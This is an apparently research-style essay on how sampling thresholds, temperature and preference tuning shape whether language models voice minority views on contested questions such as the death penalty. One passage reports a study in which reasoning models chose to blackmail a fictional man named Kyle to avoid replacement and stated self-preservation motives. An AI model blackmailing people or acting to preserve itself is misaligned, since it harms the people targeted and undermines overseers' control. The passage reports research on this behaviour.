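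| Setting | Probability of "justified" | Chance of seeing it in 10 answers | Answers for a 95% chance (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, top-k 3 | 0 | 0 | No number is enough |
| Temperature 1, top-k 4 | 5.2% | 41% | 56 |
| Temperature 1, no truncation | 5.0% | 40% | 58 |
| Temperature 2, no truncation | 2.7% | 24% | 109 |
| Temperature 2, then min-p 0.1 | 11.7% | 71% | 24 |

The real case for permissive sampling is that a high temperature can make a minority word more common, provided the threshold is loose enough to admit the word and tight enough to exclude junk. With the same five words at a temperature of 1, "justified" would have a probability of only 5.1%. Very high temperatures would bring it close to 20%, an equal share among the five.

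The 11.7% results from the chosen temperature and doesn't describe how the model distributes its answers by default. That isn't a drawback for a user who wants to see more than one side, but a survey researcher who reported it as the model's level of support for executions would be reporting more than twice the model's default figure.

Real models also lack the wide gap between sensible words and junk that the example depends on. Roush and colleagues found that min-p sometimes admitted thousands of tokens at a single step at a temperature of 2. When they forced eight models to write 8,000 tokens, the quality of min-p texts collapsed above a temperature of 1.6 with m = 0.1. With m = 0.3, the texts still scored above 4 out of 10 at a temperature of 2.5. But in the death-penalty example, m = 0.3 at a temperature of 2 would exclude "justified", whose probability is 0.29 times the top token's.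 A setting strict enough to preserve the quality of a long text can therefore remove the word that the higher temperature was meant to make more likely.

Some evidence also suggests that hotter sampling breaks answers more often than it changes their conclusions, though this evidence comes from questions with correct answers. La Rosa measured the accuracy of the answers that models finished at temperature 1.3 without truncation. For three of the six models that lost the most accuracy overall, the accuracy of these answers was within a point of that of greedy decoding, and for the other three it was lower.

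### Why cutting step by step differs from cutting whole answers

Truncation samplers rescale the remaining probabilities at every step, so the boost each surviving answer gets depends on how much probability the rule discarded at the steps that produce it. Truncation can therefore change the odds between two surviving answers. Whole-answer renormalisation, which removes some complete answers and draws from the rest in their original proportions, would preserve those odds.

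Suppose a model opens half its answers with "Courts make mistakes" and always goes on to oppose executions. It opens the other half with "Some crimes are monstrous". After that opening, it supports executions in one standard phrase with a probability of 0.40, and opposes them in six different phrases with 0.10 each. Treat each opening and each phrase as a single token. The full distribution supports executions 20% of the time. Top-k sampling gives these results:

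| k | Support, rescaling at each step | Support, rescaling whole answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 27% |
| 4 | 29% | 24% |
| 7 | 20% | 20% |

A tight threshold doubles the probability of support for executions in this case because it deletes most of the opposing phrases after the second opening and rescales the probabilities of the remaining phrases. Opposition becomes less likely only because the model has more ways of wording it. Widening the threshold here halves the probability of a minority stance, whereas in the earlier example it raised one from zero. As the threshold widens and more alternatives enter, the probability of a stance can rise from zero, peak and then decline.

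Kempton and Burrell (2025), in *Local Normalization Distortion and the Thermodynamic Formalism of Decoding Strategies*, call the effect of rescaling at each step local normalization distortion. They measure it as 1 / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ), where Zᵢ is the total probability of the tokens kept at step i. This is the factor by which a surviving answer's probability grows. In their worked example, "The cat sat on a fence" has a probability of 0.038 when whole strings are rescaled and 0.125 when each step is rescaled. Over texts of 100 tokens, they found much less distortion under nucleus sampling than under top-k. One reason is that nucleus sampling at p = 0.95 never discards more than 5% of the probability at a step, while top-k may discard most of it when many words are plausible.

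The distortion can even make the less probable of two texts appear more often. *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with a four-letter alphabet in which the model assigns "ab" a higher probability than "ba", but top-k sampling with k = 2 produces "ba" more often. Whole-answer sampling isn't an obvious improvement, however. The researchers approximated it on Pythia, a family of small open research models, by generating many texts and accepting or rejecting each according to its probability. In most configurations, the resulting text was less like human text than the output of ordinary step-by-step sampling.

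Temperature raises the same problem. Zhang and colleagues describe a model that chooses between two openings with equal probability. One leads to two texts with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, the other to two texts with probabilities of 0.25 each. Applying a temperature of 0.5 to the probabilities of whole texts would raise the first opening's share to 58%, because that opening leads to the most likely text. Applying temperature at each step instead would leave the openings at 50% each, whatever the temperature. If the two openings stood for opposite stances, stepwise temperature could change the wording within a stance but not the probability of either stance.

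Locally typical sampling is another exception, because a tight setting can drop the most likely token and with it the majority stance. Khanbayov and Kurban found that with τ = 0.2, it would have dropped that token at 8.8% of their recorded steps.

### Many routes and small shifts

The single word "justified" may make the problem look too simple, because people can begin to defend executions in many ways. Suppose the next token is "wrong" with probability 0.60, each of three other opposing words with probability 0.10, and each of twenty supporting words with probability 0.005. Without truncation, the model supports executions 10% of the time. Top-p at 0.9 keeps only the four opposing words, as does min-p at 0.05. Raising top-p to 0.99 admits 18 of the supporting words and increases support from zero to 9.1%.

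This is a good reason not to judge a stance by its most likely word. Someone who saw only that each supporting word had a probability of 0.5% could wrongly conclude that a wider threshold wouldn't increase support. But this doesn't refute the general argument, since stance probability already adds up every route, and support still ends up no higher than 10% once the threshold is removed. The bound also holds, because it counts all the discarded probability, however many words share it.

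Small shifts can also accumulate over a long answer. Suppose that each token has a 0.05% chance of being a word, such as "unless", that would turn an opposing answer into a supporting one. If a narrow threshold always removes these words, no answers would change stance this way. With a threshold wide enough to keep them, 9.5% of answers would change stance over 200 tokens (1 − 0.9995²⁰⁰).

Junk tokens accumulate in the same way. If the wider threshold also lets in junk with a probability of 0.5% per step, about 63% of 200-token answers will contain some. Roush and colleagues attribute the collapse of long texts to small sampling errors, each of which pushes the model further from text it can continue well. If a single junk token were enough to spoil an answer, 9.5% of answers would still change verdict, but only about 3.5% would change verdict and remain readable. Over a long answer, a wider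 threshold is therefore an advantage only where the words it admits can still change the verdict and seldom damage the text.

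## Forking tokens: where an answer commits to its position

A word admitted by a wider threshold can change an answer's verdict only if the model samples it before the verdict is settled. Researchers look for points where the verdict is still open by cutting a finished answer short, changing the next word or sentence, and generating the rest many times. They have done this mostly for mathematics, factual questions and simple decisions. There is much less evidence on moral verdicts, and most of it is indirect.

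### Forks, commitment points and synonyms

A forking token is a token whose choice substantially changes the distribution of final outcomes. For example, if 2% of answers end up supporting executions after one word and 90% do after another, the choice between those words is a fork. A commitment point is the position after which nearly every continuation ends in the same stance. An answer can reach its commitment point at a fork or gradually.

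Forks differ from high-entropy tokens, which occur where a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Two invented steps show the difference:

| Text so far | Next token | Entropy | Answers that end in support for executions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Executing people is" | wrong, immoral, unjust or indefensible, 0.25 each | 1.39 nats | 0% after every word |
| "On balance, I" | oppose 0.96, support 0.04 | 0.17 nats | 0% after "oppose", 100% after "support" |

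The fork comes after "On balance, I", where the next word determines the verdict even though that word is almost certain. The next word is much harder to predict after "Executing people is", but all four options there lead to the same verdict, so looking for the fork where the next word is most uncertain would lead to the wrong step.

In *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, Pang, Cao and Luo (2025) criticise earlier studies for treating every high-entropy position as a fork, even where the alternatives were "company" and "company's". They trained versions of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to judge whether two figures in company documents state the same fact. To find forks, they took the positions with the highest entropy, swapped in likely alternatives and generated several continuations from each. They counted a position as a fork only if, for at least one alternative, the share of continuations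 that reached a different final answer exceeded a set threshold. This rules out synonyms, but it can still miss a fork like "oppose" or "support" if the entropy there is low.

The words at the forks differed depending on how the model was trained. In the version that learned first from human explanations, common forks included "different", "not" and "no". Connecting words such as "but", "if" and "because" were more prominent in versions trained in two other ways.

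### Resampling an answer token by token

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, developed a method that checks every position in an answer:

1. Generate a base answer by greedy decoding, and record the likeliest next tokens at each position.
2. At each position, select up to ten of those tokens, leaving out any with a probability below 5%.
3. For each selected token, keep the base answer up to that position, add the token and sample 30 continuations.
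4. Have a second model read each completed text and extract its final answer, such as A, B, C or D.
5. Calculate the outcome distribution for each token, which is the probability-weighted share of its continuations that reach each final answer. Average these distributions over the tokens at a position, again weighted by probability.
6. Test whether the averaged distribution changes abruptly somewhere along the base answer.

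In the last step, the researchers measure how far each position's distribution is from the distribution at the start of the answer. They then fit a statistical model made of straight-line segments to these distances, and count an abrupt change if the data favour at least one break over none by more than nine to one.

The researchers also calculate a survival rate, which is the estimated chance of reaching the end of the answer without drawing a token that would shift the outcome distribution by more than a set distance. To do this, they add up the probabilities of all such alternatives to the base answer's token at each position. On a question with two possible answers, their main setting corresponds to a shift of at least 42 percentage points.

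Bigelow and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on 30 questions from each of seven tasks. Each base answer took about a million tokens and cost about $2. The whole study cost about $500.

| Task | Answers with an abrupt change | Average survival rate |
|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of four names | 63% | 0.30 |
| Exam questions from many subjects | 43% | 0.13 |
| Questions that combine several facts | 32% | 0.26 |
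| Multiple-choice mathematics | 30% | 0.33 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 27% | 0.18 |
| Short stories with two permitted endings | 7% | 0.27 |
| Tracking coin flips | 0% | 0.20 |

Most answers had no abrupt change, except in the task with names. Yet the survival rates imply that 67% to 87% of answers would draw at least one token that redirects them. Small risks at many positions can add up to rates this high.

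Some forks came where a reader would expect them. One question depended on identifying an actress from her date of birth. The correct name, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until the 34th token, where the base answer named Mia Sara instead. After that, nearly all continuations ended with Sara. Other forks came at tokens that looked trivial. In a problem about energy use, an opening bracket after "weekly consumption" made $3,528 the most likely answer, while a different token there made it $504.

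The 5% minimum limits what these results imply about truncation. Nucleus sampling at 0.95 already keeps every token with a probability above 5%, and so does min-p at 0.05. Common settings therefore already allow the forks that Bigelow and colleagues found, and the study did not test the rarer tokens that a wider threshold would add. A researcher could adapt the method by sampling, at each position, only from tokens that the wider of two thresholds keeps and the narrower one discards. For a 150-token answer, 30 continuations per position would take about 340,000 tokens, which is feasible with a small open-weight model.

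### Resampling whole sentences

Many recent models write a long reasoning trace before their answer, and testing every token in it would take a lot of computation. In *Thought Anchors* (2025), Bogdan, Macar and colleagues resampled sentences instead. They chose ten hard mathematics problems that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model solved between a quarter and three-quarters of the time. For each problem they generated one correct and one incorrect trace, averaging 144 sentences.

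For each sentence, the researchers sampled 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that restarted just before it, then compared the final answers. To avoid counting paraphrases as changes, they used only replacement sentences whose meaning differed enough from the original. They treated the model as having converged once more than 98% of continuations gave the same answer, which is a practical definition of a commitment point.

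Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step changed the final answer more than sentences that carried out calculations. But when the researchers interrupted the model's reasoning and forced an immediate answer, calculations appeared to matter most. An earlier plan may already have made a calculation inevitable, but the model still can't give the right answer until it has done that calculation. So where the model appears to commit to an answer depends on whether researchers force an answer or let it finish.

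*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) applied sentence resampling to a scenario in which a model can blackmail a man named Kyle by threatening to reveal his affair. For each of four open-weight reasoning models, the researchers collected 20 traces that ended in blackmail and sampled 100 continuations per sentence. The models often restated a removed idea later in the trace, so the researchers kept resampling until it stayed out.

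Statements about self-preservation usually disappeared after one to four rounds, and removing them hardly changed the outcome. Sentences that formed a plan, such as proposing to send Kyle a threatening email, had more influence. So a model can state a value prominently without its decision depending on it. The outcome here was an action, though, and the results may not apply to opinions on contested questions. Both sentence studies also sampled at a fixed top-p of 0.95, so neither shows which additional forks would appear at a higher top-p.

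### Answers settled before the text states them

An answer's commitment point can come well before its stated verdict. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Does a Language Model Commit?* using simple arithmetic questions, such as whether the sum of four numbers is even. They had Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, write a few lines of working before giving a verdict. At each token before the verdict, they compared the probabilities of a "yes" ending and a "no" ending.

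They placed commitment at the first position where the eventual answer had at least 88% of the combined probability and then stayed ahead until the verdict. On average, this came 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict, which appeared 37 to 54 tokens into the response. When the model had to say which of two sums was larger, its preference typically settled after about five tokens. It got 16% of those comparisons wrong, and in some cases it had settled on the wrong answer early.

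Reasoning models can take much longer to settle. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, choose moves in a grid containing a key, a locked door and a goal. They interrupted its reasoning at many points, forced a choice among the four moves and recorded the probability of each. Over 1,276 decisions, the move the model eventually made had an average probability of 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 in the final quarter.

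In the median case, the preferred move stopped changing 49% of the way through the reasoning. In the 753 decisions where the researchers could identify an explicit commitment to a move in the text, it came a median of 523 tokens after the preference had settled. But the change was gradual, and the preferred move switched six times on average before it settled.

Both studies identify the point of commitment in hindsight, from the single path the model took. A different token after that point might still have changed the answer, and only resampling from there could show how often. But the results suggest that if a reasoning model settles on a moral verdict partway through its reasoning, loosening the truncation threshold only for the visible answer will mostly change the wording.

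### What is known about moral verdicts

There seems to be no published fork analysis of moral verdicts, and none of the experiments above covers political answers. The nearest evidence on moral questions comes from reading reasoning traces without resampling them. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. A judge model checked 9,819 traces from three reasoning models for early commitment, defined as taking a side in the first third of the analysis, before properly weighing both parties. The judge ignored any opening summary of the story.

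By this definition, 58.3% of traces committed early. The rate was 51.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 55.1% for DeepSeek R1 and 68.4% for QwQ-32B. Human annotators checked 99 traces and agreed with the judge on 87%. However, the judge's instructions included the final verdict, which could have made an early lean easier to spot. The 58.3% also measures only how often traces stated a view early. It doesn't show that the outcome was already fixed, since another draw might have ended differently.

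van Nuenen and Sachdeva also varied whether the verdict came before or after the explanation. A model that has to begin with its verdict commits at the opening words, before it has written any reasons that could change the result. Across 100 conflicts and four other model versions, the order changed 22.8% of verdicts. When the researchers repeated the original prompt on the full set of conflicts, 8.3% of verdicts changed. The gap probably overstates the effect, because the 100 conflicts included a larger share of close calls than the full set. Even so, a threshold experiment could give different results depending on where the prompt puts the verdict.

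An opening "yes" or "no" is also an unreliable label. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, ran 1.35 million trials on 20 moral dilemmas with ten models. Huang varied whether the question asked about approval or opposition, and which answer option came first. A consistent model that says "yes" to one question should say "no" to the other. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning scored −0.91, meaning it usually said "no" to both.

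Huang attributed −0.70 of that score to the word "no", −0.21 to the order of the options, and almost none to a preference for rejecting the proposed action. If a wider threshold let such a model begin with "yes" more often, its moral position might still be the same. Judging the decision a model writes in free text avoids this problem. Two judge models from different developers agreed on 99.3% of the decisions that both scored.

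A change in moral reasoning is not necessarily a fork either. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, asked three models to work through moral scenarios in four steps. At each step, a scoring model divided 100 points among five ethical theories, including duty-based ethics and utilitarianism. The leading theory changed in 55% to 58% of transitions between consecutive steps, and only 16% to 18% of responses kept the same one throughout. The most common leading theory at each step averaged only 23 to 29 points, so some switches may reflect small differences in emphasis. A model can also switch from duties to consequences without this affecting its verdict.

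### An opening word, a framing sentence and a late "however"

An invented example shows which forks a wider threshold could affect. A model answers the question "Should the state execute murderers?" in one of these ways:

- It gives its verdict in the first word. "No" has a probability of 0.96 and "Yes" 0.03.
- It begins with a framing sentence, "The main issue is the". The next word is "risk" (0.80) or "danger" (0.16) of executing an innocent person, or "suffering" (0.03) of victims' families.
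- It gives several reasons against executions. The next sentence starts with "So" (0.80), "Therefore" (0.16) or "However" (0.03).

The remaining 0.01 at each step belongs to junk. Nucleus sampling at 0.95 excludes "Yes", "suffering" and "However", and widening it to 0.99 admits all of them. The table assumes that nothing else about the answer changes:

| Newly admitted word | Support for executions after the words already kept | Support after the new word | Overall support at top-p 0.95 | Overall support at top-p 0.99 |
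|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" as the first word | 1% | 95% | 1% | 3.8% |
| "suffering" in a framing sentence | 2% | 42% | 2% | 3.2% |
| "However", before any verdict | 2% | 32% | 2% | 2.9% |
| "However", after the answer has said "No" | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0.06% |

Each new word has the same probability, about 3% after rescaling. The gain in support is that probability times the difference between the two support rates. "Yes" adds the most because it almost determines the verdict. "Suffering" adds less because many answers that start by discussing victims' families still end by rejecting executions.

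"However" can change an answer's position even late in the answer if it hasn't yet given a verdict. After the answer has said "No", the word usually introduces an opposing argument that the answer then rejects, as in "However, supporters believe that executions deter murder". In that case, a looser truncation threshold would make more answers look balanced without making more of them supportive.

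Changing the setting from 0.95 to 0.99 affects only forks whose minority word is excluded at 0.95 but included at 0.99. An experiment could therefore find no effect on a question with a clear fork, either because the minority stance was already available at 0.95 or because it was still excluded at 0.99.

### Gradual commitment and verdicts fixed by the prompt

An answer may commit to its position gradually over many words, rather than at a single word as in the example. Macar and colleagues found this pattern with multiple-choice questions that included a misleading hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion. They took 40 reasoning traces that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, pasted longer and longer portions of each into a prompt without the hint, and sampled 100 completions each time. The share of completions that gave the hinted answer usually rose gradually, with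 no jump at a single sentence.

If moral answers commit to a position in the same way, replacing one token will seldom change the stance. A wider threshold could still change it because the threshold applies at every step, but only if most of the extra words favour the same side. Otherwise their effects would largely cancel out. Testing tokens one at a time could miss the combined effect, which would appear only in complete answers.

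The prompt may also determine the verdict before the model writes anything. In the Reddit study, GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict in all three runs for 96.1% of conflicts, but 17.2% of its verdicts changed when van Nuenen and Sachdeva retold the same conflicts from a different point of view. The model's verdict therefore depended more on how the conflict was told than on the random draw.

The agreement across runs was measured at a temperature of 0.4, however, which makes minority verdicts rarer. If a single token decides between two verdicts and the less likely one has a probability of 10% at a temperature of 1, that probability falls to about 0.4% at a temperature of 0.4. Some conflicts that looked settled could therefore have had a fork that the low temperature hid.

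## Why preference-tuned models leave little for a wider threshold to admit

A wider threshold can only admit tokens to which the model gives some probability. Preference tuning concentrates probability on very few tokens at each step, so a tuned model has less probability below the usual cut-off than a base model does. The standard measure of this narrowing, the branching factor, counts plausible next tokens. A low count does not by itself show that the model has few opinions.

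### The branching factor

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, picture a model's possible answers as a tree that branches at every token. The branching factor is the average number of branches:

B = exp(H(Y) / N)

H(Y) is the entropy of the distribution over whole answers to a prompt, and N is the number of tokens in an answer. Dividing H(Y) by N gives the average uncertainty per token, and the exponential turns that into a number of equally likely options. B is 1 if only one token is possible at each step, and 2 if two tokens are equally likely at each step.

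Nobody can list every possible answer, so Yang and colleagues estimate B from 50 sampled answers per prompt. For short answers, they average the entropy at each step. For long ones, they divide the negative log-probability of the sampled text by its length, which approaches that average as the text gets longer. The estimates are too low because 50 samples miss many rare continuations.

The main experiments sample at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9, and the researchers calculate the entropy after truncation. In the earlier death-penalty example, the branching factor at that step is 3.7 for the full distribution but 2.3 for the three words that a top-p of 0.9 keeps. If a model gives "oppose" a probability of 96%, the step counts as having a single option, whether "support" has 3% or 0%. The published figures therefore describe the choice among words inside an ordinary threshold and give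 little information about the words just outside it.

### How much tuning narrows the choice

Yang and colleagues compared base and tuned versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, two older families of open-weight models from Meta. The models answered exam questions, wrote news articles and short stories, wrote text that had to avoid a list of banned words, and continued random strings. Tuning divided the branching factor by 2 to 5 overall and by up to 10 at the start of an answer, where it fell from about 12 to 1.2. Tuning had a larger effect than model size, model generation or the amount of information in the prompt. Its effect was milder in OLMo-2, a family of open research models.

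The branching factor also usually falls as an answer gets longer, even with random strings, which have no meaning for the model to settle on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of an answer with random ones. The branching factor jumped and then generally fell again, in both base and tuned models. So a model seems to narrow its choices by conditioning on what it has already written. Tuning lowers the starting branching factor and makes it fall faster early on.

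If tuned models have few plausible tokens, changing the sampler should affect them less. Yang and colleagues tested this on 200 science and mathematics questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, and averaged accuracy over 64 runs:

| Model | T = 0.6, p = 0.9 | T = 1, p = 0.9 | T = 1, p = 1 | Largest relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct (tuned) | 78.5% | 77.5% | 75.9% | 3% |
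| Llama-3-70B (base) | 78.0% | 72.0% | 63.5% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (tuned to reason) | 66.3% | 62.7% | 59.7% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (tuned) | 63.0% | 57.5% | 50.5% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 54.0% | 47.0% | 37.0% | 31% |

The researchers summarise this as a change of under 10% for tuned models and up to 31% for base models. That summary understates the change for tuned models, since Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost 20%, slightly more than the larger base model. With the threshold removed at a temperature of 1, the tuned models lost between 1.6 and 7 points, and the base models lost 8.5 and 10.

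These are accuracy scores, so they mostly show how much damage the extra tokens do, not whether opinions shifted.

At a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.9, the gap in branching factor nearly disappears on these questions, with 1.28 for the tuned 70-billion-parameter model and 1.31 for its base version. Yet the standard deviation of accuracy with single answers was 16.4 points for the tuned model and 27.8 for the base model. Two models can thus have almost the same number of plausible tokens even if one's final answers vary much more than the other's.

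A few words from a tuned model can narrow a base model's output too. In a "nudging" experiment, the base version of Llama-3-70B wrote the answers, but a small tuned model supplied one word whenever the base model's top token had a low probability. Most of these interventions came early, and the base model's branching factor dropped. Yang and colleagues infer that the base model can already produce low-branching continuations, and that tuning trains it to start them with openings such as "Sure". Some of the drop may come from the procedure itself, because the tuned model took over where the base model was least certain. An opening like "Sure" also affects the tone of an answer more than the stance it takes.

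### Preference data that favour familiar text

One proposed cause of the narrowing is that people who compare answers like familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They used HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters score each response separately for correctness and for overall helpfulness, and picked out 6,874 pairs of responses with equal correctness. Raters tended to find the response that a base model considered more probable more helpful. The researchers write the reward that tuning tries to maximise as:

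r(y) = r_true(y) + α log P_base(y) + noise

Here r_true is the real merit of answer y, and α is the pull of familiarity. They estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. Tuning usually includes a penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting model. Under that penalty, answers of equal merit end up with probabilities proportional to:

P_base(y)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which acts like a low temperature applied to whole answers. Suppose a base model gives two equally good answers probabilities of 80% and 20%. The second falls to 5.9% with γ = 2 and to 0.1% with γ = 5. The estimates of α rest on average log-probabilities per token and on one rating scale, so they don't establish the value of γ for any real model.

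Typicality bias acts on individual texts, so it can strengthen or weaken the majority opinion. If two opposite answers are equally probable under the base model, sharpening leaves them equal. Sharpening can also turn a minority opinion into the majority. Suppose a base model assigns a probability of 0.20 to one stock sentence supporting executions, and 0.10 to each of eight different sentences opposing them. With γ = 5, support rises from 20% to 80%, because the stock sentence is the most probable single text.

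Developers also use models as judges, and *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that these judges give higher ratings to text they can easily predict. The paper itself finds that tuning makes a model's writing more predictable but barely changes which text it rates highly as a judge.

### Objectives that reward the best answer

Preference tuning would narrow a model's answers even if the raters were unbiased. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, imagine that 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% another. A perfectly accurate reward model would score the first slightly higher, and a language model trained only to maximise the reward would give that answer every time.

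Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method, limits this with the penalty β. Its ideal solution is:

P(y) ∝ P_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

P_ref is the reference model, the model before this stage. Direct preference optimization (DPO) targets the same solution but trains on the compared pairs without a separate reward model. For two answers, the tuned model's odds are the reference model's odds multiplied by the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β.

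Suppose the reference model supports executions in 10% of its answers, and raters prefer the opposing answer by 60 to 40. Tuning with β = 1 lowers support to 6.9%, and tuning with β = 0.1 lowers it to 0.19%, even though 40% of raters prefer the supporting answer. In the second case, a user who removed the threshold would need nearly 1,600 answers for a 95% chance of seeing the view at least once, compared with about 28 before tuning.

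The reference model's leanings also persist after tuning. If it gives a view 10% support and raters split evenly, support stays at 10% rather than moving to 50%. If it gives a view no probability, no reward can raise that above zero. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse. They sampled pairs of responses from two small models and found that the reference model usually gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability. They acknowledge that length may explain much of this. Every extra token lowers a text's probability, so a long response tends to be much less probable than a short one even if both express the same view.

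Researchers disagree about why preference tuning narrows a model's answers. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that where groups disagree, standard RLHF and DPO amplify majority preferences by several orders of magnitude. It traces this to the penalty for departing from the reference model, because a single setting controls both closeness to that model and variety. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the narrowing to reward maximisation itself and argues that the penalty only opposes it. The two accounts are compatible, since maximising reward pushes the model towards one answer and the usual penalty pushes back without restoring the balance among raters.

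Rewarding variety directly can make a model produce nonsense. When Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B, a small open model, to match the proportions of raters' preferences, the perplexity of its text rose to about 2,344, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF, because the objective had spread probability over meaningless strings. A version that rewarded variety only among texts that were plausible under the reference model avoided this, much as truncation does during sampling.

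### Narrow demonstrations and house positions

Developers usually begin tuning with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate demonstration answers. If every demonstration on a topic takes the same side, or if they all stay neutral, the model learns to give other stances very little probability. In the neutral case, a looser threshold would mostly produce new versions of the same balanced overview.

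The nearest evidence comes from *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026), which followed Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, through each stage of its training and sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks. The "Think" version learned from about 2.3 million examples written by just two other models. On PRISM, used to test for a single perspective on contested topics, the embedding diversity of its answers fell by 78%.

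Variety of wording held up or rose. On story prompts, a score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the Think model, while embedding diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. This is what the wording hypothesis predicts for a tuned model, though the result comes from stories and the threshold did not change.

Karouzos and colleagues also used an entailment classifier to check whether answers contradicted one another. In the Instruct version, which had more varied training data, contradictions on PRISM no longer outweighed agreement, and the researchers interpreted this as a loss of variety in stance as well as form. Contradictions still outweighed agreement in the Think version, but they may reflect incoherence rather than several real positions. The researchers could not tell which perspectives had disappeared. No one chose the two source models for their opinions,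 so the experiment shows the effect of a narrow source of answers, and it applies to a deliberate policy on contested questions only by analogy.

Studies differ on which stage does most of the narrowing. The table gives each loss as a share of the base model's level:

| Study | Model and task | Measure | Lost in supervised fine-tuning | Lost in preference stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Open RLHF checkpoints, stories | Branching factor | 42% | 4% |
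| Zhang and colleagues | Tulu-3 70B, poems | Embeddings | 54% | 22% |
| Karouzos and colleagues | Olmo 3 Think, 15 tasks | Embeddings | 62% | 4% |
| Karouzos and colleagues | Olmo 3 Instruct, 15 tasks | Embeddings | 38% | 23% |

Supervised fine-tuning accounts for most of the loss of diversity here, but not in every case. In the 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2, Yang and colleagues found that DPO caused a 25.6% drop and supervised fine-tuning a 14.9% drop. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it.

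Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have to narrow a model. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), researchers trained thousands of tiny models on artificial languages. Some models ended up less varied than the language and others more varied, depending on the amount of data and the starting point. The Instruct version of Olmo 3 started from the narrowed Think model, and fine-tuning on data from more sources restored a median of 40% of the lost diversity.

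### Why few plausible tokens need not mean one stance

It is tempting to conclude that a model with 1.2 plausible tokens per step has only one opinion. The arithmetic doesn't support this. Suppose an answer has 200 tokens, of which 199 are certain, and the remaining one is an even choice between "support" and "oppose". The entropy of the answer is ln 2, or 0.693 nats, so:

B = exp(0.693 / 200) ≈ 1.003

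A model that is evenly divided on the death penalty can therefore have a branching factor barely above the minimum. If the rest of the answer has a branching factor of 1.2, the split raises the whole answer's branching factor only to 1.203. Yang and colleagues put the sampling variation in some of their estimates at about 0.01, so an experiment with that precision would not detect the split.

A low branching factor also allows an enormous number of texts. At 1.2 options per token, a 200-token answer has 1.2²⁰⁰ effective versions, or about 7 quadrillion, which could all take one stance or be divided among several. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the branching factor is 2 for an even choice between near-synonyms but stays close to 1 when a rare token would completely change what follows.

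What decides whether a wider threshold helps is the probability of the minority token at the fork. The next table varies that probability in a 200-token answer where every other token is certain:

| Minority token's probability | Branching factor | Share at top-p 0.95 | Share at top-p 0.99 | Share without truncation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0035 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 8% | 1.0014 | 8% | 8% | 8% |
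| 3% | 1.0007 | 0 | 3% | 3% |
| 0.5% | 1.0002 | 0 | 0 | 0.5% |

All four branching factors would round to 1.00, but raising the threshold from 0.95 to 0.99 allows a new stance only in the third row. A researcher can tell these cases apart by checking the model's untruncated probabilities at the point where the stances diverge and adding up the probabilities of the other routes to the same stance.

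*Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024) shows how little probability a tuned model can leave for the alternative. In one test, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, had to name the colour of a marble drawn at random from a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles. The correct probability for red is 50.2%, but the model gave it 99.7%. That left at most 0.3% for "blue", so even a top-p of 0.99 would exclude it. The question isn't a moral one, but the same pattern on a contested question would put the minority view in the last row of the table.

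Counting distinct meanings measures stances better than counting tokens, though the result depends on the questions. In Liu's study, 40% to 79% of TruthfulQA questions drew answers that all fell into one cluster of meaning after tuning. But TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, so a single cluster may just be the correct answer.

### Wider sampling from base models

A wider threshold can admit more from a base model than from a tuned one, but much of it isn't an answer. When Lovering and colleagues gave base models sentences about drawing coloured marbles, the two colours in the text received 30% to 54% of the next-token probability, compared with 54% to 100% in the tuned versions. The tuned models had extra instructions, and some of the other words would also have continued the sentence sensibly. Even so, a base model asked about the death penalty may similarly write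 something other than an opinion on it.

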